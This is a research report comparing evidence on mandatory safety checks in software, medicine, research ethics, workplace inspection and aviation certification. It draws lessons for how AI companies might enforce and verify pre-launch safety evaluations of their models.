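Microsoft launched its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) in July 2004. It requires product teams to consider security from the planning stage and pass a security check before release. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) explains that a central security group assigns each team an adviser, known as its "security buddy". The team works out how attackers might target each component, scans and reviews the code, and tests it with malformed input.

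The central group carries out a Final Security Review two to six months before the software is finished, when the code is stable. The reviewers recheck bugs that were first reported as security problems and later dismissed, to make sure the dismissals were correct. An AI company could have someone outside the team do the same with checkpoints labeled as minor variants.

Microsoft tried most of the SDL on Windows Server 2003 before making it official, and compared the results with those for Windows 2000, which it had developed without the SDL. A security bulletin is a public notice about one or more flaws and how to fix them.

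| What Microsoft counted | Windows 2000 | Windows Server 2003 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security bulletins | 62 | 24 | 61% |
| Critical or important bulletins, first 320 days | 40 | 9 | 78% |

The first row comes from eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* and the second from Microsoft. In an interview published by Microsoft, Howard gave a third figure, 63% fewer critical or important vulnerabilities in the first year. The figures differ partly because they count different things over different periods, but all show a large improvement.

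The totals don't show what the final review would have achieved alone, because education, enforcement and management pressure all came at the same time. Microsoft's *When It Comes to Protection from Vulnerabilities, Process Trumps “Many Eyes”* puts the cost of training more than 13,000 Windows employees at over $200 million, and the company also had the code of Windows Server 2003 reviewed line by line. Lipner and Howard say the effort would have been much harder without the support of Microsoft's top managers.

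The counts are also open to question. Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) acknowledges that the company had no "important" rating when it released Windows 2000 and later re-rated the old bulletins itself. The number of bulletins also depends on how hard people look for flaws, which may have differed between the two products. Across the company, bulletins fell from 72 in 2002 to 51 in 2003 and 45 in 2004, so most of the decline came before the SDL's official launch. Lipner and Howard themselves called firm conclusions "premature".

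Outsiders have provided some evidence that the SDL reduces vulnerabilities. Route Fifty's *When software development produces a lemon, make lemonade* (2014) quotes the US National Security Agency as noting that the number of Microsoft vulnerabilities in a public database had fallen since the company adopted the SDL. The database is independent of Microsoft, but the comparison doesn't isolate the SDL's effect. Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* also cites tests by an outside researcher, Dan Kaminsky, who fed malformed input to the company's software and found significantly fewer vulnerabilities. These tests are better evidence than a count of bulletins because they depend less on which products other people chose to attack.

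The most useful lesson for AI companies may be to do the work early. Microsoft's security group thought that working out the threats during design did the most good. If staged attacks in the final review found many flaws, Lipner and Howard wanted the team to fix them and also return to the earlier steps it had done badly. By the same reasoning, if a model's last evaluation surprises everyone, the company should question its tests on earlier checkpoints.

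### Approval by outsiders

DORA, a research group at Google Cloud, surveys people who develop and run software. In DORA's *State of DevOps 2019*, respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if their organization required a senior manager or an external board to approve significant changes. The researchers found no evidence that this kind of approval reduced the share of changes that failed.

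The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence against boards than it looks. DORA measures performance partly by how often a team releases software and how long each change takes, and waiting for a board makes both worse by definition. The failure rate is a fairer test, but the survey covers a single point in time, and a company with many failures may have introduced a board because of them. DORA says organizations often respond to problems this way. The respondents were also people the researchers and their contacts could reach, not a random sample.

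Britain's Financial Conduct Authority had better data, because it examined records of over a million technology changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. Its *Implementing Technology Change* reports that approval boards passed more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that some boards didn't reject a single change all year. Major changes caused an incident 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes.

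These figures don't show that boards cause failures, because firms send their riskiest changes to a board, and the 3.8% might have been higher without one. A board with a high approval rate may also have encouraged teams to fix problems beforehand. But a board that rejects nothing for a year could easily be a formality, and the same would be true of an AI company's safety reviewers.

The FCA also found that firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old had proportionally fewer incidents. Perhaps staff had learned how the rules worked, or perhaps well-run firms have less need to change them. An AI company that rewrites its launch procedure every few months may lose some of this benefit.

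DORA recommends that a colleague on the team approve each change, rather than the engineer who made it, with automated tests to catch mistakes early. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* also advises companies to identify high-risk changes for extra scrutiny, and the launch of a frontier model fits that description. Respondents whose teams clearly understood the approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group, a finding that should be easy to apply. Engineers can plan for an evaluation if they know who approves it, what the approver needs and how long approval will take.

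### Harms too rare to count

A gate for AI models is meant to prevent disasters that may never have happened before, and a survey of ordinary software failures can't show whether it would. Suppose one launch in 1,000 leads to a disaster, and a gate would halve that rate. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to compare about 47,000 launches with the gate to 47,000 without it, which is more frontier models than any AI company will ever launch.

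A failure rate also counts a broken button and a stolen customer database equally. In the FCA's data, technology changes caused 7.4% of the incidents that affected customers but 24% of the incidents that firms classed as high severity. If a board stopped only the few worst changes, the total number of failures would hardly fall, but customers would be much better off.

Most software companies can also undo a mistake. Facebook can correct its website several times a day, and Google can easily replace a faulty version. A company can withdraw an AI model from its own servers too, but it can't recall a model that thieves have copied or that it has published for anyone to download. So it is reasonable to accept more delay before releasing a model than before changing a website.

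The same argument could be used to defend a useless gate, because if disasters are too rare to count, a gate that never stops anything will appear to work for years. A company would learn more about its gate from twenty tests of it than from twenty years without a disaster. In each test, it could submit an old checkpoint with a known dangerous capability as if it were new, and see whether the evaluators find the capability and the managers refuse to launch.

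### Security in performance reviews

Microsoft later added incentives. In April 2024, a US government review board called its security culture inadequate after hackers linked to China read American officials' email. That August, Microsoft's chief people officer, Kathleen Hogan, told staff that security would be a "core priority" in every employee's performance review. Verdict's *Microsoft links security accountability to employee promotion according to internal memo* reports that employees who aren't proactive about security may miss promotions and pay rises.

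Microsoft had already decided to base part of its senior executives' pay on security. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that security would determine a third of the individual-performance part of their bonuses. That gives an incentive to the people who set schedules, whom engineers can't overrule. The incentive is vaguer for other employees. Their reviews affect their bonuses, but Microsoft didn't specify how much difference the new priority would make, according to GeekWire.

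Hogan wrote that the new priority was "not a check-the-box compliance exercise", but it could become one. An employee has to describe her contribution to security, and a finished course is easier to describe than a flaw she avoided by thinking carefully. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, she will favor the course if her manager can't judge the rest of her work.

In April 2025 Microsoft reported that 99% of its employees had completed its compulsory security courses, but the phishing experiments are a reason not to expect much from course attendance alone. Microsoft also said it had devoted the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to security. Even if its products have become safer since, the extra labor could explain the improvement without the performance reviews having had any effect.

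Microsoft could find out more by comparing its own teams. Some managers presumably give security much more weight in reviews than others do. If their teams began fixing known flaws faster after August 2024 and other teams didn't, the reviews would be a plausible cause, though managers who care about security may also run their teams differently in other ways. An AI company could get a clearer answer by introducing such a rule in randomly chosen teams first.

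### Error budgets

Google has a different kind of incentive for reliability, called an error budget. A product team and the engineers who keep its service running agree on a target, such as having the service available 99.9% of the time. The remaining 0.1% is the budget, which allows 43.2 minutes of downtime in 30 days. Once the team has used up those minutes, it has to stop releasing new features until the service is back within its target, although it can still make urgent repairs.

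If a careless release takes the service down for 30 minutes, the team has 13.2 minutes of its downtime budget left, and another 15-minute outage would stop its releases. Developers who want to keep releasing now have their own reason to test carefully, so the reliability engineers don't have to plead with them. The rule also limits excessive caution, because a team with most of its budget left can take more risks.

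An error budget combines several of the methods that might make engineers comply. The team helps set the target, is rewarded with the freedom to release when it meets the target, and is forced to stop releasing when it doesn't. Google's published accounts mostly describe how the system works rather than measure it against an alternative. Teams that adopt an error budget also need good monitoring, which could improve reliability on its own.

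Safety evaluations have no equivalent of the monthly budget of 43.2 minutes of downtime. Downtime is easy to measure, happens often enough to keep a running total, and users return once service is restored. Nobody would accept a monthly allowance of help with biological weapons. Test scores also don't measure harm. Astra's score on a biology test, for example, doesn't show how likely the model is to contribute to an attack. A company can use the score as a launch threshold, but can't subtract it from a budget.

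The company could, however, set a budget for lapses in its own procedure. For example, a product team might be allowed two late or incomplete evaluations a year, after which its next launch would have to wait until it had caught up. The lapses would be easy to count, and managers would have a reason to protect the time for testing. But teams might treat the two exceptions as an entitlement, as the parents in Haifa apparently did with the fine for late collection. To avoid this, the company should exclude evaluations for the most serious risks from the allowance.

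### Champions and workshops

Many software companies appoint security champions, developers who spend part of their time on security within their own product team. Champions answer colleagues' questions, notice risky changes early and ask the central security group for help. Microsoft's security buddies had a similar purpose but came from the central group. Champions know the product better than buddies do and can more easily speak to colleagues without seeming to interfere. But they usually report to the manager whose launch they may have to delay, so they can't replace an independent reviewer.

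It is hard to tell how much champions achieve, because a company that appoints them probably takes security more seriously in other ways too. Google's records do show that engineers will contribute checks when the company makes it easy. By January 2018, 162 people had written 733 checks for its Java compiler, and 125 of the 146 analysis tools in its code review system came from outside the team that ran the system. Contributors had often just struggled with a bug and wanted to spare others the trouble, so they favored checks for bugs that waste developers' time. An AI company that asks product engineers for test ideas might likewise receive many about failures that annoy users and few about bioweapons, so its specialists would have to add those.

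DORA's survey also compares ways of spreading new methods through a company. Communities of practice, in which people doing similar work share what they learn, existed at 57% of the top performers and 24% of the low performers. Training centers were more common among the low performers, at 27% compared with 14%. DORA warns that trainers who no longer do the work may lose touch with it, and that people may abandon new habits when they return to their teams. But poor results may also lead companies to set up training centers. The survey measured performance in software delivery, not security.

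Lipner and Howard had a better experience with training when the whole team took it together just before a period of security work. The session usually lasted half a day, and everyone could use what they learned straight away. They admit that this is an impression from Microsoft's security group rather than a measurement, but it suggests that a sensible time for a workshop on elicitation is the week before a team starts an evaluation.

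The researchers Charles Weir, Ingolf Becker and Lynne Blair tested security workshops with more than 80 developers at eight organizations. The developers played a game about security decisions, identified threats to their own product, and planned how to present the most important ones to their product managers. That last exercise could help engineers who, like those Ali and colleagues heard about, don't control their own schedule. Weir and his colleagues found that the teams improved their security practices and persuaded managers to prioritize some problems, even where no security specialist was available.

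The outside researchers had no employer's record to defend, but they were evaluating workshops they had designed themselves. They relied heavily on what participants told them and had no comparison group of teams that went without the workshops. Some participating teams might have improved anyway, especially if their employers had agreed to the trial because they were already worried about security. The meeting with the product manager is probably the most promising part for an AI company. An engineer who says that elicitation needs ten days, and can explain what a two-day test would miss, gives the manager something to put in the schedule.

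## Evidence from other fields with mandatory safety checks

Doctors, academic researchers and aircraft engineers all face mandatory checks, and studies have measured how many of them comply or what happened to the people the checks are meant to protect. How much an AI company can learn from these studies depends on whether the check is the same every time, like a surgeon's checklist, or different for each case, like elicitation. It also depends on whether outsiders can tell if the check was done well, and whether the checker relies on the person being checked for a salary or just for cooperation.

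### Clinical trials reported late

A 2007 US law requires the sponsor of a clinical trial (the company, university or agency responsible for it) to post the results on a public registry within one year after the final measurement of the trial's main outcome. People disagreed for a decade about which trials the law covered. A rule that took effect in 2017 settled the question and let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, fine late sponsors more than $10,000 a day.

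DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked all 4,209 trials they could identify as due to report results by September 2019. Sponsors had reported 1,722 of them (40.9%) on time and 2,686 (63.8%) at all. The on-time share had stopped rising by July 2018. DeVito and colleagues estimate that strict enforcement would have raised more than $4 billion in fines, but they found no fines or other public enforcement action under the rule.

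The deadline had some effect even though no sponsors were being fined. Submissions rose sharply as it approached, and the median trial was only 59 days late. Compliance also varied widely between sponsors. After adjustment for other features of the trials, the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other nonprofit sponsors, and about 12 times as high for the sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest. The US government's own trials had the lowest rate of on-time reporting, at 31.4%.

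DeVito and colleagues suggest that experience and good internal procedures help sponsors report on time. A large drug company employs people to file results, whereas a hospital doctor who has run one trial probably has to learn the registry's format in her spare time. Much of the lateness may therefore come from the difficulty of filing. A fine wouldn't make filing easier, though it might persuade a university to hire someone to do it. DeVito and colleagues expect fines to improve compliance, and they may be right, but their data can't show it because no group of sponsors was fined.

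The FDA has since threatened a few sponsors, and those sponsors seem to comply. In 2021 it sent its first notice of noncompliance to Acceleron Pharma, which then posted results it had left off the registry. Ocugen submitted its data within the 30 days its notice allowed, according to TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results*. But Fierce Biotech's *FDA urges clinical trial sponsors to report the results of their studies* reports that by April 2026 the agency had sent only eight of these notices, along with 232 preliminary ones over 13 years. Russo (2026), *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, adds two more from October.

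In March 2026 the FDA reminded more than 2,200 sponsors and investigators about more than 3,000 trials with missing or unfinished results. Its eight notices of noncompliance amount to fewer than three for every 1,000 of those trials. The FDA explains in its public table *ClinicalTrials.gov - Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* that a sponsor risks a fine if it doesn't correct the problem within 30 days of a notice. A sponsor can therefore wait for a notice, file the results and pay nothing. An AI company would create the same incentive to wait if it let a team launch with an evaluation outstanding and sent a reminder later.

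The FDA's analysis in 2026 found no results for 29.6% of the trials that probably had to report, compared with 36.2% in DeVito and colleagues' data. Reporting may have improved, but the two analyses may not have counted the same kinds of trial. If it did improve, one reason could be public pressure, such as the website DeVito and colleagues run, which names every overdue trial and its sponsor. After campaigners petitioned the FDA, it agreed to publish its preliminary notices but refused to impose fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

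These figures cover whether and when sponsors reported, not the quality of their reports. DeVito and colleagues cite earlier research that found registry entries generally good, and in many respects more complete than journal articles. This may be because the registry requires results in a fixed tabular form and checks them before publication. An AI company could do the same with evaluation reports by requiring entries for the checkpoint, the elicitation methods and the computing budget.

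### Stanford's review before funding

Stanford University has tested a mandatory review, the Ethics and Society Review, on AI researchers. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe its first year in *ESR*. Researchers who apply to one of the university's AI funding programs write a page or more on how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. A panel of faculty from several disciplines reads the statement, and the program releases no money until the review is complete.

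The panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for further responses from all six large projects and 10 of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every proposal. On 26 of the small projects, its members raised a risk that the researchers hadn't mentioned, so the review was evidently more than a formality. Other reviews that reject nothing can be a formality, like those by the approval boards at some British financial firms.

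Lead researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey. Of these, 58% felt that the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. The interviews suggest a smaller effect. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, four could name something specific they had changed, and one of these was considering rebuilding the whole project around privacy. Six others expected an effect later, and five saw none. The remaining researcher said the review might have changed the project, but the panel's concerns were about data collection that was already finished.

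Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the researchers thought about ethics beforehand, and that some had applied to the program because of the review. They also had no comparison group. But the survey suggests why the requirement mattered. Among researchers whose proposals passed without further questions, 37% said they would take part again only if they had to. A voluntary review would have missed these researchers, just as responsible-AI volunteers miss teams that never ask for help.

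Some details would be easy to copy. In early statements, researchers tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organizers began asking for specific steps to reduce it. Teams could similarly be asked to describe in an evaluation report what they did to make the model succeed, instead of whether they think it is safe. The panelists' first comments were anonymous, which protected their relations with colleagues. Anonymity might also make OpenAI's dissent reports franker, although in a small team the author would be easy to guess. The researchers mostly asked for more guidance, such as examples of good statements and a list of common problems.

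The Stanford review took little time, however. One researcher said the team spent two hours thinking up bad uses for the technology because they didn't "want to be embarrassed" in front of the panel. A safety evaluation can take weeks, and embarrassment may be a weaker motive when a launch is at stake.

### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, required each paper to include a statement of its possible effects on society, good and bad. Nearly all papers included one, and *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) analyzes all 1,898 statements. But authors could satisfy the rule with very little thought. The organizers gave limited guidance and let authors whose work was theoretical write that they foresaw no effect on society, according to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021).

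A poor statement also carried little risk. The organizers asked reviewers to check whether the statement was adequate, but didn't reject papers on the statement alone. If reviewers flagged a paper for ethical concerns and its technical reviews were strong, the organizers sent it to ethics advisers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that 13 papers reached this stage. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed a problematic data set. Those consequences were serious, but fewer than one paper reached the advisers for every hundred the conference published.

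This evidence doesn't prove that most statements were perfunctory. A paper that proves something about an algorithm may honestly need only a short statement, and a long one may be padding. Readers can see how specific a statement is, but not whether the author thought about harm before writing it. The next year NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist.

NeurIPS and Stanford asked similar researchers for similar statements, but Stanford's request seems to have achieved more. The two systems differed in several ways at once. Stanford asked before the research began, delayed funding until a panel had reviewed the statement, and sent every applicant comments. NeurIPS asked once the paper was finished, when researchers could do little except describe their work. Bernstein and colleagues put most weight on the timing and the control of funds, which seems reasonable, but researchers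 were not randomly assigned to the two systems.

### The surgical checklist

In 2008 the World Health Organization published a 19-item checklist for surgery. The surgical team stops before the anesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. In a pilot at eight hospitals around the world, deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8% after the hospitals adopted the checklist, according to *Utilization of surgical safety checklists by urological surgeons in Germany*. *Surgical checklists* reports that complications fell by 36%.

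The Canadian province of Ontario then required public reporting on surgical checklist use from its hospitals, which reported using one in nearly every operation. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared the three months before each hospital adopted the checklist with three months afterward. Their study, the largest of the 13 in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, covered 109,341 patients before adoption and 106,360 after. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

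Chance can't explain the difference between the Ontario and pilot results. If deaths in Ontario had fallen by the same proportion as in the pilot, about 400 patients would have died in the second period. The actual rate corresponds to about 690 deaths. A much smaller benefit is still possible.

One explanation is that the pilot exaggerated the effect. It compared the same hospitals before and after they adopted the checklist, with no control group, so any other improvement in care would have been credited to the checklist. The staff also knew that researchers were watching. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* reviewed 25 later studies and found that the checklist did not consistently reduce complications after surgery.

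Ontario's patients also had a lower death rate to begin with, less than half the pilot's. Part of that difference must come from a different mix of operations. But a checklist reminder to give antibiotics on time doesn't help a hospital that already does so.

Another possibility is that staff filled in the form without doing the checks. Hospitals reported their own checklist use, and ticking a box takes a second. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, an audit of a neurosurgical center in Nepal, found that staff filled in the checklist for 62% of emergency operations but marked the surgical site in only 20%. The audit covered only one center, so it can't establish what happened in Ontario.

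Hospitals in South Carolina could join a voluntary program that helped them adapt the checklist and train their surgical teams. Haynes and colleagues (2017) found that deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013 at the 14 hospitals that completed the program. At the other 44 hospitals, the rate rose from 3.50% to 3.71%. Death rates in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes this comparison stronger than the pilot's.

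This is still not a fair comparison of voluntary and mandatory adoption. Three-quarters of the South Carolina hospitals didn't finish the program, and the 14 that did probably had managers who cared more about safety and might have improved anyway. South Carolina also had years to get the checklist working, while Urbach and colleagues looked at the first few months in Ontario. The explanation that best fits the results is that the pilot overstated the benefit and the checklist works only where people use it properly, which takes training and time. If so, Ontario's mistake was to count forms, and a mandate might have done better with the kind of help South Carolina gave its hospitals. Similarly, an AI company whose teams report 98% completion of an elicitation checklist would still know little about whether they used it properly.

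### Monitoring hand washing

Forms can be inaccurate, so some hospitals have tried sensors. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) studied radio badges that tracked whether individual caregivers cleaned their hands when they should. The researchers followed 71 hospital units for three and a half years. The study covered more than 5,200 caregivers in 42 hospitals, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*.

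Monitoring caregivers with badges produced a large rise in hygiene compliance, which is often below 50% in hospitals. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, caregivers without badges didn't change their habits. A general hygiene campaign is therefore an unlikely explanation for the rise. But compliance peaked in month 20, and after three years it had fallen back to the level of the first month of monitoring. At that pace it would take ten years to lose the whole gain, so the system was still doing some good.

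Several units stopped the monitoring, and their compliance fell below where it had been before the badges. This looks like crowding out in a real workplace, for a duty that was always compulsory. In terms of the earlier inequality, the badges raised the chance of detection, p, but weakened caregivers' own reasons for washing, v, and the loss became visible only when p fell again. Hengchen Dai, one of the researchers, offers roughly this explanation in Becker's Hospital Review's *Monitoring hand hygiene may decrease compliance in the long run without follow-up*, but she adds that the team has no data on the psychology. Staff may instead have taken the removal as a sign that managers no longer cared, or hygiene may already have been slipping in the units that gave up the badges.

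Units with better compliance at the start gained more from the badges than units with worse compliance, which is evidence against treating monitoring as a remedy for careless teams. Perhaps managers in the better units looked at the data and talked to their staff about it. Staats and colleagues conclude that managers need to stay involved after installing such a system.

A company could log evaluations in much the same way, since the serving system already has data on which tests ran on which checkpoint. If the company later stopped logging to save money, the hospital results suggest that teams might test less than they did before logging began. The log would show that a test ran but not how well it was done, just as a sensor can register that a nurse used the soap dispenser but not how well she washed.

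### Random inspections in California

Unlike sensors, which monitor everyone continuously, inspectors visit only a few workplaces. California chose some of these at random, which let researchers measure the effect of inspections. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar uninspected ones between 1996 and 2006, all in industries with many injuries.

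Injuries fell by an average of 9.5% after an inspection, and the cost of compensating injured workers fell by 26%, according to the Department of Labor's review of *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. Sales, employment, credit ratings and the companies' chances of survival didn't measurably change.

At least some of the improvement was probably real. If it had come only from managers discouraging workers from claiming for minor injuries, the remaining claims would have been more serious and the average cost per claim would have gone up. The two figures imply that the average went down by about 18%.

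Levine (2012) told Congress that he and his colleagues had analyzed the inspections the way scientists analyze a clinical trial. The Department of Labor more cautiously rated the evidence "moderate". The researchers didn't have the list from which the state had drawn the inspected firms, so they picked the comparison firms themselves. Inspectors also had some discretion over which visits to make, and a firm that had been selected but never visited could have ended up in the comparison group. The department still thought the inspections caused at least part of the improvement, because the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

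This is the best evidence in favor of enforcement by outsiders, though it can't separate the effect of fearing a fine from the effect of the inspector's advice. For AI companies, the random selection may be the useful part, because a company doesn't have the resources to repeat every evaluation. In the earlier illustration, an engineer neglected elicitation because her conviction and the threat of a sanction totaled 4 units, less than the 6 units of friction. Suppose an independent team repeats one evaluation in four, chosen at random, and recognizes a careless one 80% of the time. The chance of detection rises from 0.05 to 0.2 and the threat from 1 unit to 4. Her total is then 7 units, which exceeds the friction, so she does the work properly.

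The numbers are invented. A workplace inspector also has an easier job than a team repeating an evaluation, because she can compare a machine with a written standard. The team needs the old checkpoint, a good deal of computing power and enough skill to do better than the first team, and it might succeed only by happening on a prompt that nobody could have been expected to try.

### Boeing's engineers and the regulator

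Unlike California's inspectors, the people who check aircraft designs often work for the company they are checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few staff to review every new Boeing design itself, so Boeing employees do much of the work on its behalf (Stars and Stripes, 2021). They are supposed to put safety first and act independently, but Boeing still pays them. Evaluators inside an AI company are in a similar position, because they test a model for the company that wants to sell it.

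In Boeing's own 2016 survey of these employees, roughly one in three respondents felt "potential undue pressure" from managers, according to Fox Business' *FAA to review Boeing employee reports of pressure over safety issues*. In 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX had killed 346 people, the FAA interviewed some of these employees, and 35% of them raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence (Aviación al Día, 2021). One complained that design engineers "don't listen and keep pushing". Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* reports that 24.1% had some concern of this kind in a later survey that Boeing commissioned.

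Aviation Week writes that concerns seem to be lessening. They may be, but the surveys differed in their questions and respondents. HeraldNet's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* notes that it wasn't clear how many employees the FAA had interviewed in 2021 or how representative they were. Employees may also answer a regulator differently from how they would answer a consultant their employer hired.

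The surveys measure pressure on engineers, but not how often they approved parts they had doubts about. An engineer can feel pushed and still refuse to sign. Even so, 24.1% is a lot when an aircraft needs many approvals. If six of these engineers, chosen at random, each approved part of a design, there would be an 81% chance that at least one of them was among the 24.1%.

Boeing says it takes the matter seriously and has reminded managers to respect the unit's independence. The FAA has tried to enforce that independence, sending letters of investigation about undue pressure in June 2019 and March 2020, according to Claims Journal (2020). But the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2024) found in October that the FAA still had trouble dealing with allegations of such pressure.

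A Senate Commerce Committee report describes an engineer named Kucera who had to test engines for the FAA while also preparing them to pass. He said this "would cross a line that should not be crossed". A product engineer is in much the same position when she has to elicit dangerous capabilities from a model she is trying to launch.

Moving the checker to another organization doesn't fully remove the pressure, because FAA staff feel it too. The Mitre Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, sent a survey to 7,000 of them, and a quarter responded. AVweb's *Survey Says FAA Inspectors Feel Pressure To Accommodate Business* reports that their answers suggested they felt pressure to accommodate industry at the expense of safety. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *FAA's 'cozy' relationship with Boeing at issue again after Alaska Air blowout* reports that 43% of respondents to surveys in early 2020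 didn't believe the agency delegated its authority appropriately. Outside assessors at AI companies don't take a salary from the developer, but they need its permission to see the model and presumably want to be invited back.

### How closely these checks resemble a safety evaluation

| Check | Same every time? | Can outsiders see the quality? | Does the checker depend on the checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
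| Trial reporting | Yes, a fixed format | Dates easily, content mostly | No |
| Stanford's review | Same questions, different projects | The statement, but not the thought behind it | A little, as colleagues |
| NeurIPS statements | Same heading, few standards | The statement, but not the thought behind it | No, but reviewers had little power |
| Surgical checklist | Yes, 19 items | The form, but not the attention | Yes, the team checks itself |
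| Hand-hygiene badges | Yes | Whether, but not how well | No, a sensor records it |
| Workplace inspections | Same rules, different hazards | Yes, injuries show up in claims | No |
| Boeing's certification | Same rules, new designs | Only with expert knowledge | Yes, as employees |
| Safety evaluation | Benchmarks yes, elicitation no | Dates easily, effort hardly at all | Usually, as employees or for access |

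A safety evaluation consists of two checks, and different cases apply to each. The first is running a required benchmark on a given checkpoint by a given date, which is much like filing trial results or washing hands. The task is standard and a computer can record it, so the evidence on deadlines, dedicated staff and monitoring should carry over fairly well, including the lesson from hospitals that monitoring has to continue.

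Elicitation is closer to certifying a new aircraft. It requires judgment, the people best able to do it usually work for the developer, and a poor job looks much like a good one until something goes wrong. California could use injury claims to check whether its inspections worked. An AI company has no comparable data, so it would have to check its evaluations by repeating some of them or submitting checkpoints with known dangers.

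The stakes for the person who complies also differ. Reporting a trial can embarrass a company whose drug has failed, but it doesn't usually stop a sale. Boeing's is the only case in which a careful checker could hold up a product on which the company had staked a great deal of money, and a quarter to a third of the people asked in that case reported pressure or conflicts of interest. The surgical and hospital figures probably make compliance look easier than it would be for an engineer whose result could postpone a launch.
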